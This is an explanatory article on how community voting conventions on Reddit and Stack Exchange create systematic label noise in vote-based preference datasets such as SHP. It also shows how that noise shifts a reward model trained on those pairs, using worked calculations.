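# Community Voting Conventions as Label Noise in Preference Data Scraped from Forums

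## What a vote-based preference dataset contains

A vote-based preference dataset contains pairs of replies to the same forum post, with the reply that got more votes labelled as the better one. Developers train language models on these pairs because forum users have already made far more judgements than any company could buy from annotators. Reddit alone held more than 27 billion posts and comments in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026).

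A voting convention is whatever the members of a community take an upvote or a downvote to express, whether or not anyone has written it down. In one community an upvote means that a reply helped, while in another it means that the reply was funny or that the voter agrees with it. A few communities ask members to upvote what they disagree with. The target preference is what the developer wants the label to mean, usually that one reply is more helpful than the other. Where the convention differs from the target preference, the dataset contains labels that are wrong for the developer's purpose.

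### From votes to a reward model

A forum reply's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Reddit adds one, so a reply with no votes has a score of 1. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, a reply with no votes has a score of 0. Two replies to the same post form a preference pair if their scores differ. The post serves as the prompt, and the label marks the higher-scoring reply as preferred.

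A reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, the reward. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a large forum-vote study from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, describes the usual way to build one. The developer replaces a language model's last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that turns the model's internal state at the end of the reply into a reward. Training then adjusts the network so that preferred replies get higher rewards.

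What connects rewards to labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for paired comparisons. It is the assumption that the chance of reply A beating reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance. If A's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these chances.

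For each pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled winner:

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Training minimises the average of this quantity over the dataset. Suppose the model currently gives A a reward 2 higher than B's. If the label also favours A, the loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13, and the model changes little. If the label favours B, the loss is −log 0.12, or about 2.13, and the gradient with respect to the rewards is more than seven times as large. A wrong label therefore has the most effect on pairs that the model already ranks correctly and with confidence.

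The loss doesn't use information such as the vote margin, the time of posting or the name of the community unless the developer adds it, so a pair from a joke forum has the same form as a pair from a medical forum.

Developers then use the reward model to steer a language model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N replies to a prompt and the system outputs the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In the method that Wang and colleagues use, the model writes a group of replies, and training makes those with above-average rewards more probable. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. Developers can also use forum votes less directly, by training the reward model on them first and then fine-tuning it on a smaller set of labels from annotators. In the first two uses, a mistake about what votes mean directly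 affects the text that users read. For example, if the reward model has learned to score quips above answers, best-of-N sampling will choose a quip over an answer.

### How SHP turns Reddit threads into pairs

The best-documented dataset of this kind is Stanford Human Preferences, or SHP, which Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky at Stanford released in 2023. It has 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits, as Reddit calls its topic communities. The team intended the labels to reflect helpfulness, and it chose subreddits on four criteria:

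1. The subreddit was well known, with at least 100,000 subscribers.
2. Its posts could be expected to pose a question or give an instruction.
3. Its members valued replies for how helpful they were.
4. Replies had to rest on something objective and not entirely on personal experience. The team's example is askscience as against AskAmericans.

The third criterion is already a judgement about voting conventions, and the team offers no measurement to support it. The judgement seems safe for askbaking or askengineers, but less obviously so for changemyview, where members try to argue a poster out of an opinion, or for asksciencefiction, where they answer questions about fictional worlds from inside the fiction. The last two subreddits supply 74,591 pairs, 19% of the total.

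The communities are also unequal in size. Askengineers has 62,888 pairs, while asksocialscience has 3,041. Four subreddits (askengineers, askculinary, askbaking and changemyview) account for 53% of the dataset, so a model trained on the whole dataset learns mostly from their voters.

Reddit makes it very hard to retrieve anything beyond a subreddit's 1,000 top-scoring posts of all time. The team therefore took those 1,000 posts and used Reddit's search function to look for the 25 posts most similar to each, which yielded up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. They kept only unedited text posts from before 2023 that had no adult content and a score of at least 10, and only replies with a score of at least 2. They dropped posts and replies by moderators and deleted users, along with replies by the post's author.

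The team scraped at most 50 replies from each post. This cap keeps a few enormous threads from dominating, but one post can still yield up to 1,225 pairs, the number of ways to choose two replies out of 50. Pairs from the same thread are far from independent, since a single popular joke could be the winner in as many as 49 of them.

Finally, the team assigned 90% of each subreddit's posts to training, 5% to validation and 5% to testing, so that no post appears in two parts. A FLAN-T5-xl model (an open language model from Google with about 3 billion parameters) trained on all 18 subreddits picks the labelled winner in 72–73% of test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure measures agreement with voters, because the test labels come from votes just as the training labels do. If voters in a subreddit favour jokes, a model that has learned to prefer jokes there would be scored as correct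 for choosing them.

### The timestamp rule

More people see early replies, which gives them an advantage in votes regardless of quality. If an early reply outscores a later one, the difference may reflect only its extra time on the page. SHP therefore keeps only pairs in which the later reply scored higher despite having less time to collect votes.

The dataset card, the page that describes the data, gives this rule in two contradictory forms. In the introduction, the Stanford team explains that a preference for A over B is inferred only if A was written after B and still has the higher score. The definition of the `seconds_difference` column agrees, since it gives the number of seconds by which the preferred reply came after the other one, which is never negative. The list of selection rules, however, has the reverse, with the preferred reply written "no later than" the other. The introduction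 and the column definition must be right, because the argument about visibility makes sense only in that direction. "No later than" looks like a slip for "no earlier than". Subtracting the losing reply's creation time from the winning reply's in every row would settle the matter.

A complete example comes from SHP-2, the larger successor that the same group released later in 2023. On the Stack Exchange site for academics, someone who had anonymously refereed a paper asked how to respond if its author asked, "did you review my paper?" The first reply, posted on 31 March 2017 at 19:46 UTC, mentions a referee whom the authors later thanked by name and concludes that a truthful yes is fine. The second reply, posted 23,048 seconds (about six hours and 24 minutes) later, tells the story of Howard Percy Robertson, who refereed a famous paper by Einstein and Rosen and, as far as anyone knows, never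 told Einstein.

The first reply has a score of 2 and the second a score of 5. The later reply has the higher score, so the pair qualifies and the Robertson story is labeled as preferred. If the scores were reversed, the pair would not be in the dataset.

Under this rule, a head start cannot explain the second reply's three extra points, but the reason for them is still unclear. Voters may have found the reply more useful, or they may have enjoyed its anecdote about Einstein. The rule also doesn't remove other distortions, such as herding, the tendency of voters to follow a score they can already see.

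### What happens to downvoted replies

A score of 2 on Reddit means one more upvote than downvotes. SHP's minimum therefore removes every reply with more downvotes than upvotes, equal numbers of each, or no votes at all. If a community downvotes jokes or bad advice, the replies it buries are missing from SHP, and a reward model trained on the dataset gets no examples of them losing a comparison. All remaining comparisons are between replies that the community at least mildly liked.

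SHP-2 has 4.8 million pairs from 129 domains, some of them subreddits and the rest Stack Exchange sites. The Reddit part keeps the old minimum. For Stack Exchange, the dataset's creators required a post score of at least 5 and accepted answers with any nonzero score, including negative ones. They reasoned that Stack Exchange is moderated more strictly, so a negative score there probably marks an answer as inaccurate rather than toxic, which is a useful signal. This is plausible, but it makes the labels depend on what both downvotes and upvotes mean on each site. Combining the two parts of SHP-2 also mixes two scoring scales, since the votes that give scores of 2 and 5 in the example above would give 3 and 6 on Reddit.

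### Other datasets built on votes

Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic were early users of forum votes for language-model training. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), they proposed preference model pre-training, which trains a preference model on forum pairs before training it on annotators' labels. A year earlier, *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, by Xiang Gao and colleagues at Microsoft, introduced DialogRPT, a family of models that predict how many upvotes and replies a Reddit comment will attract. Two larger collections, the public dataset *StackExchange Paired* and the pairs that Wang and colleagues collected for WorldPM, rely on Stack Exchange.

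| Dataset | Forums | How pairs arise | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 18 subreddits | Later reply has the higher score; both score at least 2 | 385,563 pairs |
| SHP-2 | Reddit and Stack Exchange, 129 domains | Same timing rule; negative scores allowed on Stack Exchange | 4.8 million pairs |
| Askell and colleagues | Stack Exchange and Reddit, among others | Two replies with different ratings | Reddit pairs never released |
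| DialogRPT | Reddit | Two replies in the same context, compared on upvotes or on further replies | 133 million pairs |
| *StackExchange Paired* | Stack Exchange | Better-rated answer comes first; at most 10 pairs per question | 10 to 100 million examples |
| WorldPM | Stack Exchange; Reddit and Quora for comparison | Two replies with different scores | About 15 million pairs; 800,000 per forum in the comparison |

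The construction rules differ in ways that change what a label means. For WorldPM, Wang and colleagues count the questioner's acceptance of an answer as one more upvote, which mixes one person's verdict with the crowd's. They accept any difference in score, so one of their published training examples labels an answer with 11 upvotes as better than one with 8. They also found that most Stack Exchange posts have only one reply and so cannot yield a pair.

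### Random and systematic label noise

Label noise means labels that differ from the target preference. Its harm depends heavily on whether the errors are random or systematic.

Noise is random when every label has the same chance of being wrong, whatever the replies contain and wherever they come from. Take a type of pair for which the target preference favours A with probability p, and let ε be the chance that a label flips. The share of labels in favour of A is then

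(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

With p at 80% and ε at 10%, A's share is 74%. Random noise pulls the share towards one half, but A keeps its majority as long as ε is below one half. The reward model predicts the preference with less confidence and needs more data, but with enough data it still ranks the two replies correctly.

Noise is systematic when the chance of an error depends on the content of the replies or their source. The formula still holds, but each kind of pair has its own ε. If ε is 90% for pairs from one community, the share in favour of A falls from 80% to 26%, so the model learns the wrong order, and more data of the same kind increases its confidence in that order.

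The overall error rate does not distinguish random label errors from systematic ones. Two datasets of 1,000 pairs could each have 100 wrong labels, scattered at random in one but all from a single community in the other, where members upvote what they disagree with. A random sample of labels would show about 10% errors in both, but a model trained on the second dataset would learn a consistently wrong preference about one kind of text.

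A voting convention produces systematic noise because members of a community apply the same habit to every reply they read. Under a reversed convention, where votes run against the target preference, most of the community's labels are wrong. Under a shifted criterion, where votes reward another quality such as wit or agreement, many labels are right by accident, since the funnier reply is sometimes also the more helpful one, but the errors all favor the quality being rewarded. A large number of votes does not remove this bias. If a joke beats a careful answer by 400 points to 3, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the label reliably records which reply the community found funnier.

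Forum votes contain random noise too. When one reply has a score of 3 and another has a score of 2, a single reader's vote may have decided which one is labeled as preferred.

Whether a label counts as noise depends on what the model is meant to learn. Gao and colleagues wanted to predict which comments people would find engaging, so for them a label that favors a highly upvoted joke is correct. Wang and colleagues go further and object to the assumption that forum data is noisy. They treat apparent contradictions between votes as genuine human preferences, from which a model should learn what people have in common. This is reasonable for modeling forum users in general, but less useful to a developer who wants helpful replies, because a community may genuinely prefer a joke to a more helpful reply.

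### Getting Reddit data in 2026

As of December 2026, it is very difficult to go back and collect better labels for an old Reddit dataset. Researchers used to rely on Pushshift, an archive of Reddit's history that anyone could download. *A System for Dynamically Tracking Content Moderation on Reddit* (Baker and Kadiyala, 2026) reports that Pushshift closed to the public in 2023 after a dispute with Reddit and later reopened only to moderators, each for their own community. The replacement described in the paper uses Reddit's official programming interface (API), at no more than 1,000 requests every ten minutes. It records posts as they appear, so it cannot recover earlier ones.

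Reddit is also ending public access to its API. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* that Reddit announced on 30 September 2026 that it would accept no new access requests after 31 October and end public access in March 2027. Unregistered apps start to lose access on 12 January. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*, counts academic researchers among those affected and notes that only partners with written agreements are exempt. Scraping the website is getting harder too. In late October Reddit said it would become a mainly logged-in site, partly to keep bots out, although visitors from search engines will still see the page they clicked on.

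Permission to use the data is a separate obstacle. Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* prohibits training machine-learning models on Reddit data without express written approval, even for non-commercial work. Academic researchers may keep copies only for as long as the immediate project strictly needs them. Reddit sells licences, and Fischer mentions deals with OpenAI and with Google, the latter reportedly worth $60 million a year. Reddit's non-advertising revenue, which includes those licences, was $48 million in the third quarter of 2026.

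The legal standing of older datasets is less clear. The Stanford team collected SHP under the API terms of the time, without a written agreement with Reddit, and noted that those terms gave only a revocable licence to copy and display user content. By the time SHP-2 appeared, Reddit's terms explicitly withheld the right to train models on that content without the rightsholders' permission, and the dataset's makers warned that the legality of such training varies by country. The Stack Exchange half of SHP-2 has a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse with attribution and under the same licence.

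Most people who hold a Reddit dataset cannot get the replies that its filters removed, so any search for voting conventions has to start from the columns in the file. In SHP, these are the texts, the scores, the posting times and the name of the subreddit.

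## Recording what a vote means in each community

The subreddit's name is the most useful column in SHP for finding voting conventions, because anyone with the dataset can use it to look up what each community asked voters to do. This should be done before any modelling, since it taklittle effort and can reveal a reversed rule that would otherwise appear much later as a puzzling statistical result. The rules cannot settle what the votes mean, because many voters never see them and others ignore them.

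### What an ordinary upvote means

A local convention is a departure from how people vote on the rest of the site, so the record should start with the site's default. Reddit's official etiquette guide, the Reddiquette, asks users to upvote what contributes to the discussion and not to downvote something just because they dislike it. The guide is voluntary, and *Upvotes?* (Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff, 2023) cites earlier research in which Reddit users rarely followed it when voting. The company behind Stack Exchange gives guidance closer to what a reward-model developer wants. According to *Why is voting important*, a help page for the company's private workplace product, Stack Internal, upvotes should go to questions and answers that show research effort and are useful and clear.

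Lu (2026), in *Advice perceptions and upvote pragmatics*, asked people what they meant by an upvote. Each of 180 participants saw a Reddit-style post about a family conflict with one reply giving advice, chose whether to vote on the reply, and picked a reason. Of the 147 who upvoted it, 56 said they agreed with the advice, 47 said it was valuable, and 39 said they liked it. One upvoter commented, "I think it is comforting but not that helpful".

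Lu also varied the wording of the reply. Opening with praise for the parent raised ratings of the adviser's warmth but did not significantly change whether participants thought the advice could solve the problem. Lu's earlier analysis of 6,621 advice comments on Reddit found that such encouragement was associated with higher scores. Voters on advice forums may therefore reward some replies for warmth that does not make readers think the advice is more effective. The experiment used a single scenario and let each participant give only one reason, so the exact split between agreement, value and liking probably won't carry over to other topics.

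Agreement also affects how people vote on opinions, though less than one might expect. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025), a survey about unspoken opinions on Reddit, participants were likely to upvote 83.0% of the viewpoints they agreed with and 65.4% of those they didn't.

An ordinary Reddit vote reflects a mixture of usefulness, agreement and liking, so a community needs no special entry just because some people vote by agreement. A community is an exception when its members vote on a different mixture, usually because someone told them to or because the forum exists for some purpose other than answering questions.

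### How to build the record

1. Read every text that a voter could have seen: the rules, the sidebar, the wiki, pinned posts, automatic comments, and the tooltips that appear when the pointer rests on a vote button. Copy the exact wording.
2. Note where each instruction appeared, and in which version of the site or app.
3. Make separate entries for posts and replies. If a rule mentions only posts, enter the convention for replies as unknown.
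4. Date each instruction, with a start and an end where possible.
5. Sample some threads and check whether people voted as instructed.

The rules list alone is not enough to establish what a vote means in a community. On r/unpopularopinion, members post opinions that they believe most people reject. Eom, Hoang and Oei (2019) observed the subreddit for three months and interviewed seven regular users and three moderators for *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion*. Members were supposed to upvote unpopular, well-written opinions and downvote popular or badly written ones, but the rules page did not clearly state this. The instruction was in a tooltip on the vote buttons and in an automatic comment at the top of each thread. Someone who read only the rules page could easily have recorded that votes there had their usual meaning.

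The automatic comment would probably also be missing from a dataset built like SHP, which leaves out replies by moderators. Researchers can look for it on the live site or in an archived copy.

The version of the site matters because voters on different versions saw different instructions. Eom and colleagues found that the tooltip worked only in Reddit's old design, so people using the redesigned site or the mobile app never saw it. The moderators later added the automatic comment, which partly solved the problem.

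The Wayback Machine, which keeps old copies of web pages, is the obvious tool for dating changes to a subreddit's vote buttons. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues studied 55 political subreddits over the period 2010 to 2018 and used archived pages to date the changes in the nine that altered their buttons. SHP includes posts from any year before 2023, so one subreddit may need several entries. The creation time of each reply shows which entry applies.

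To check how a community votes in practice, two readers can take 50 pairs from it, one per thread, and judge which reply is more helpful without seeing the scores. If they agree with the votes in 35 pairs, that is about what one would expect from ordinary voting. If they agree in only 15, voters probably favor less helpful replies, and if they agree in about 25, voters may be rewarding something unrelated to helpfulness. With 50 pairs the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the check can distinguish 70% agreement from 30% but not from 60%. The readers should also look at some live threads, because SHP contains no replies with a score below 2, and what a community downvotes can be as informative as what it upvotes.

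From the findings of Eom and colleagues, the entry for r/unpopularopinion would look like this:

| | Posts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Upvote unpopular, well-written opinions; downvote popular or badly written ones | None clearly stated |
| Where it appeared | Tooltip in the old design; automatic comment in each thread | – |
| Date observed | January to March 2019 | January to March 2019 |
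| Practice | Mixed; some members vote by agreement | Unknown |
| Kind of convention | Reversed, partly followed | Unknown until someone tests it |

### The kinds of convention

Most conventions fall into one of five kinds. Agreement and performance are both shifted criteria, but they are common enough to list separately.

| Kind | What an upvote expresses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | The voter disagrees, or thinks most people would | r/unpopularopinion, r/The10thDentist |
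| Agreement | The voter supports a proposal | Feature requests on Stack Exchange meta sites |
| Performance | The joke, insult or game move was a good one | r/RoastMe, r/AskOuija |
| No downvoting | Approval, with no button for disapproval | Some political subreddits before 2018 |
| Other shifted criterion | The reply has some other quality that the community prizes | r/asksciencefiction |

r/The10thDentist reverses the usual meaning of a vote. Members post opinions that nine people in ten would reject, and readers upvote the posts they disagree with. This rule is simpler than the one on r/unpopularopinion, where voters are supposed to judge whether an opinion is unpopular with other people. Someone there who upvotes an unpopular opinion they share is both following the rule and voting by agreement.

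A similar rule, headed "Vote the opposite of the norm", applied in a forum for unpopular opinions on Lemmy, a network of independently run servers that works much like Reddit. A moderator there, Admiral Patrick, asked members whether to drop it. Many had commented that it was confusing, and because not everyone followed it, the votes no longer showed whether an opinion was widely considered unpopular. One member wanted to keep the rule because it made the forum's purpose clear, whether or not people obeyed it. A dataset's holder should consider that moderators may keep a voting rule for reasons that have little to do with how people vote.

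Each Stack Exchange site has a companion "meta" site where users discuss how the main site should work. Votes on feature requests there express agreement or disagreement with the proposed change. A careful, well-written proposal can get a very negative score because people don't want the feature, and a short reply rejecting it may collect the votes of everyone who opposes the idea. Stack Exchange publishes the data of its meta sites in separate files, so developers can easily exclude it.

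Some forums try to prevent this kind of voting. The Effective Altruism Forum's guidelines, quoted in *Will Aldred's Shortform*, warn against giving a strong upvote merely because one agrees and wants others to see the opinion first. The same post describes a worry that people who only vote may be less in tune with the forum's norms than its most visible members. These voters help decide the labels, but an observer who judges a community by its discussions won't notice them.

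**Performance.** Users of r/RoastMe post photographs of themselves and invite insults, and readers upvote the replies they find funniest or cruellest. On r/AskOuija, each reply is a single letter, and a chain of replies spells an answer, as on a Ouija board. A preference pair from there might consist of the letters B and T, with B preferred because it led to a funnier word. Other forums, such as r/shittyaskscience, where answers are deliberately wrong, look much more like the question-and-answer format that developers want, so they are easier to include by mistake.

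**No downvoting.** Moderators could customise Reddit's old interface, which is how nine subreddits in the study by Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues changed their voting buttons. Removing the downvote button can change a label even if every voter cares only about helpfulness. Suppose ten readers find reply A helpful and eight find it misleading, while five find reply B helpful and nobody finds it misleading. With both buttons, B wins by 5 points to 2 (ignoring the extra point Reddit gives each reply). With upvotes only, A wins by 10 to 5. In practice the effect was probably weaker, because mobile app users would still have had the downvote button.

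Vote buttons may affect what people write as well as how they vote. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues classified 155 million comments and found the most demagogic language (emotional, unsupported and us-against-them rhetoric) in subreddits with no vote buttons. They treat this as an association, not proof that the buttons caused the difference.

### Did members of r/unpopularopinion follow the rule?

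Some members followed the subreddit's voting rule at least in part. One regular told Eom and colleagues that he upvoted opinions he disagreed with if they were reasonably well written and not hateful, but he did not downvote popular opinions, as the rule also required. Another member didn't know the rule existed and usually upvoted what he agreed with. Every interviewee acknowledged that popular opinions sometimes collected upvotes and reached the subreddit's front page.

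The moderators could do little to enforce the voting rule, because votes are anonymous. One called the rule "inherently unenforceable" and described it as the way voting should be. The moderators also let each voter decide what counts as unpopular. Most respondents to a survey of the subreddit were young, white and male. According to one moderator, the opinions that did well were often popular with that group but unpopular in society at large. Such a post could earn upvotes from people who agreed with it and from people following the rule.

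Outsiders weakened the convention further. When a post did very well, it appeared on r/all, the page that collects popular posts from across Reddit, and visitors who had never heard of the local rule voted by agreement. Datasets like the Stanford team's start from a subreddit's 1,000 top-scoring posts of all time. Those posts are the most likely to have attracted outsiders, so a local convention may be weaker in the dataset than in the subreddit's everyday threads.

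### Why the level of the rule matters

A post's score determines whether it enters a dataset like SHP, but only the replies' scores determine the labels. Suppose a post argues that cereal tastes better with water than with milk. Members who follow a reversed voting rule upvote it because they find the idea revolting, so it qualifies for the dataset. If they then vote on the replies in the ordinary way, the labels mean what they would mean anywhere else on Reddit. In that case, the reversed rule gives the dataset an unusual number of prompts with strange opinions but doesn't flip any labels.

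Labels flip only if voters apply the reversed rule to replies, and usually only if more than half of them do. Suppose a share q of voters find reply A more helpful than reply B, a share r apply the reversed rule, and everyone upvotes exactly one of the two. If the reversal is equally common among those who prefer A and those who prefer B, A's share of the upvotes is (1 − r)q + r(1 − q), the same formula as for random label noise. With q at 70%, A gets 62% of the upvotes if r is 20%, and 46% if r is 60%. Here, though, the noise is in the votes behind a single label, so if many people vote, a minority who reverse their votes will narrow A's lead without changing the label.

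On r/The10thDentist, the reversal applies only to posts, at least on paper, because the moderators' automatic comment asks for normal voting on comments. It is unclear whether r/unpopularopinion also reverses voting on comments. After explaining the rule for posts, Eom and colleagues write, "This voting mechanism is also used for the comments left on each post". They may mean that members should also upvote unpopular replies, or only that replies have the same two buttons. The second reading seems more likely, since their next sentence explains the number between the arrows for both posts and comments. The tooltip and the automatic comment, as they describe them, also concern the opinions that people post.

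Reversing every label from r/unpopularopinion because of its reputation would be a mistake. If members vote normally on replies, the reversal would make ordinary labels wrong.

A single thread can even have its own voting convention. When Admiral Patrick asked whether to drop the reversed rule on Lemmy, members were to upvote whichever of two comments represented the option they favoured. A scraper would turn those comments into a preference pair whose label records the result of a vote on forum policy.

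A community's voting convention affects how two replies in a thread are labelled only when the replies differ in the quality that voters care about. If moderators remove every reply that breaks a certain rule, for example, all the remaining replies obey it, so the pairs don't directly train the reward model to favour obeying it.

SHP's `upvote_ratio` column also describes the post. It gives the percentage of the post's votes that were upvotes, which is the measure of controversy used in *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features* (2019). That study acknowledges that votes may mean different things in different communities and to different users, but still treats a split reaction as informative. SHP has no such column for replies, so a reply with a score of 6 may have had five upvotes and no downvotes, or 105 upvotes and 100 downvotes.

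### What written rules leave out

Even a complete set of written rules would explain only a small part of the voting. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) estimated which features of writing help a Reddit post reach the top quarter of scores in its subreddit that month. They used 11 million posts from 100 subreddits and controlled for the author's record and the time of posting. Posts that broadly invited discussion had about 43% higher odds of success than narrow requests for help. Posts consisting mostly of questions did worse, and readable posts did better.

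Goyal and colleagues then read the rules of five communities sentence by sentence, looking for any mention of the features that raised scores. The rules covered civility, formatting and clear titles. None recommended giving numbers, making comparisons or writing about the future, all of which had helped posts succeed. The researchers call this a "policy-practice gap". The rules of r/unpopularopinion, one of the five communities, were mostly restrictions, with some requirements on formatting and civility.

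The audit covers only posts, so it provides less evidence about replies. Its five communities were also not typical, because the researchers picked ones whose voting their models could predict especially well. The pattern still makes sense, because moderators write rules mainly to explain what they will remove, and voters then choose among the replies that are left, often by unwritten standards. The record should therefore have separate entries for "no voting rule found" and "ordinary voting observed", and only a sample of threads can justify the second.

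The penalty for narrow requests also affects which posts get into SHP. A post asking for help with one specific problem is less likely to reach the required score of 10, even though people often bring such requests to AI assistants.

### SHP's 18 subreddits

None of SHP's subreddits openly reverses its votes. Grouped by what their members come for, they look like this:

| Purpose | Subreddits | Pairs | Share |
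|---|---|---|---|
| Practical and workplace questions | askengineers, askculinary, askbaking, askacademia, askhr, askcarguys | 208,989 | 54.2% |
| Scholarly questions | askscience, askphilosophy, askphysics, askanthropology, askhistorians, asksocialscience | 46,107 | 12.0% |
| Changing the poster's mind | changemyview | 41,646 | 10.8% |
| Legal and medical questions | legaladvice, askdocs, askvet | 34,200 | 8.9% |
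| Questions about fictional worlds | asksciencefiction | 32,945 | 8.5% |
| Simple explanations | explainlikeimfive | 21,676 | 5.6% |

On r/changemyview, a direct reply to a post has to challenge some part of the poster's view or ask a clarifying question, and moderators remove replies that simply agree. SHP uses only direct replies, so nearly all of its pairs from this subreddit compare one challenge with another. A reward model trained on these pairs therefore learns which kind of challenge gets more votes, and should not learn to prefer disagreement in general.

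Those labels may suit the target preference quite well. The Stanford team expanded the abbreviation "CMV" at the start of each title to "Change my view that", so each prompt is a request for a counterargument, and the most helpful answer is a persuasive one. The main risk is that readers vote for replies they agree with. If most readers already reject the poster's view, they may upvote the reply that states their own opinion most forcefully, even if another reply would do more to persuade the poster. The subreddit has a better measure of persuasion, the "delta" that a poster awards to a reply that changed their mind, but SHP has no column for it.

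The convention on r/asksciencefiction is a clearer case of a shifted criterion. When someone asks why a character didn't use an obvious escape route, members look for a reason within the story. "Because the author needed a longer plot" is the wrong sort of answer there, even if it is true, and votes tend to favour replies that give an in-world reason over those that explain the author's choice. Someone who asks an AI assistant the same question might want either. Post titles there normally begin with the name of the work in square brackets, which gives a model some chance of learning that this preference applies only to fiction.

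Other communities probably have milder shifts in what a vote means. On r/explainlikeimfive, members want explanations that a layperson can follow, so a simplified answer may beat a more accurate one. Most readers of r/legaladvice and r/askdocs cannot check the advice they vote on. The Stanford team warns that the preferred reply in SHP is not necessarily the more factual one. It mentions r/askhistorians as a heavily moderated subreddit where answers are expected to cite sources, but only 0.9% of the pairs come from it.

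With limited time, it makes sense to read r/asksciencefiction and r/changemyview first, then the largest practical subreddits, where even a slight shift in what a vote means would affect many pairs. Prediction accuracy may also help set the order. The Stanford team's pooled model agrees with the votes in 65% to 80% of test pairs, depending on the subreddit. Low agreement may mean a community has an unusual convention, but close scores or hard questions could also cause it, so it is only a reason to look more closely.

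SHP-2 adds Stack Exchange sites with more unusual aims, including one for code golf and one for puzzles. In code golf, people compete to solve a programming task in as few characters or bytes as possible. The best entries are often unreadable, so a developer who wants clear, maintainable code would want the opposite preference. Readers also upvote clever methods and entries in unlikely programming languages, so votes don't depend on length alone. On the puzzle site, the person asking already knows the answer, and a good reply finds the intended solution and shows how the clues lead to it.

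A reward model can learn to prefer such replies only when the prompt calls for them, but the prompt has to contain the relevant instruction. For training on SHP, the Stanford team recommends shortening the post until the whole input fits within 512 tokens (word fragments). This does little harm on r/changemyview, where the request comes at the start of the title. But code-golf challenges often put the rule that the shortest program wins at the very end, so a developer who trims long posts from the end would remove it.

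## Calculating how far a local convention can shift the reward model

Some recorded conventions do so little harm that a dataset's holder can ignore them, while others change what the reward model scores highly. The calculations below are for a pooled model, a single reward model trained on pairs from all communities without information about which community each pair came from. The harm to this model depends more on which pairs are mislabeled than on how many.

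### Reversals spread evenly

Take two replies, A and B, whose true rewards differ by d, so that A should win a share σ(d) of comparisons like this one. If a share e of the labels for such pairs is reversed, the label-noise formula gives A's win rate in the data:

P = (1 − e)σ(d) + eσ(−d)

With enough data, training settles on the reward difference x that best fits this win rate. The average loss is −P log σ(x) − (1 − P) log σ(−x). Its slope is σ(x) − P, which is zero when σ(x) = P, so the learned difference is

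x = ln(P / (1 − P))

As an illustration, let the true difference be 2:

| Share of labels reversed (e) | A's win rate in the data | Learned difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 80.5% | 1.42 |
| 0.3 | 65.2% | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 42.4% | −0.31 |

The order flips only when e passes 0.5. Below that, the order holds but differences shrink, and large ones shrink most. With e at 0.1, a true difference of 1 becomes 0.78 and a true difference of 4 becomes 2.05. At that e, no learned difference can exceed ln 9, about 2.20, because A never wins more than 90% of the labels.

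If a community supplies 5% of the pairs and reverses 80% of its labels, then e, the fraction of all labels reversed, is 0.04, and a reward difference of 2 shrinks to 1.74. This assumes that the community's pairs are of the same kinds as everyone else's. A developer would also have to estimate the 80%, for instance by comparing the community's votes with another community's. Best-of-N sampling would still choose the same replies, because it uses only the order of the rewards. Reinforcement learning would change the language model less, because smaller rewards offset less of the penalty for drifting, but a developer can compensate by weakening the penalty.

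Experiments with random labels also show a slow decline in accuracy. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained with a quarter of their labels randomised averaged 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. With three quarters randomised they averaged 72.2%, and they fell to roughly chance (53.2%) only when every label was random. A random label is often correct by accident, so even the 72.2% model was probably trained on more correct labels than wrong ones.

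### Reversals concentrated in one kind of comparison

A convention that rewards jokes mainly affects pairs in which exactly one reply is a joke, and a large share of those pairs may come from joke communities.

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs. Joke communities supply 5% of them, but 40% of the pairs in which exactly one reply is a joke. These numbers are invented for illustration:

| | All pairs | Pairs with exactly one joke | Joke wins |
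|---|---|---|---|
| Joke communities | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 (90%) |
| All other communities | 95,000 | 3,000 | 900 (30%) |
| Pooled | 100,000 | 5,000 | 2,700 (54%) |

A pooled model that can't distinguish the communities learns to prefer jokes by a reward difference of about 0.16. If it were trained only on the other communities, it would prefer the serious reply by 0.85.

If the joke communities had voted like everyone else, jokes would have won 600 of their 2,000 pairs instead of 1,800. So the whole change comes from 1,200 labels, or 1.2% of the dataset. Reversing the same number of labels evenly across the dataset would have reduced a reward difference of 2 to 1.92.

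If jokes win a share w of mixed pairs elsewhere and a share v in the joke communities, the pooled model starts to prefer jokes when those communities supply more than (0.5 − w) / (v − w) of the mixed pairs, which is one third in the example. A dataset's holder therefore needs to know a community's share of the relevant comparisons, which can be far larger than its share of the dataset. In SHP, r/asksciencefiction has 8.5% of the pairs, but it probably has nearly all of those that compare an explanation from inside a story with one about the author's choices, so the reward model would learn about that comparison almost entirely from this one community.

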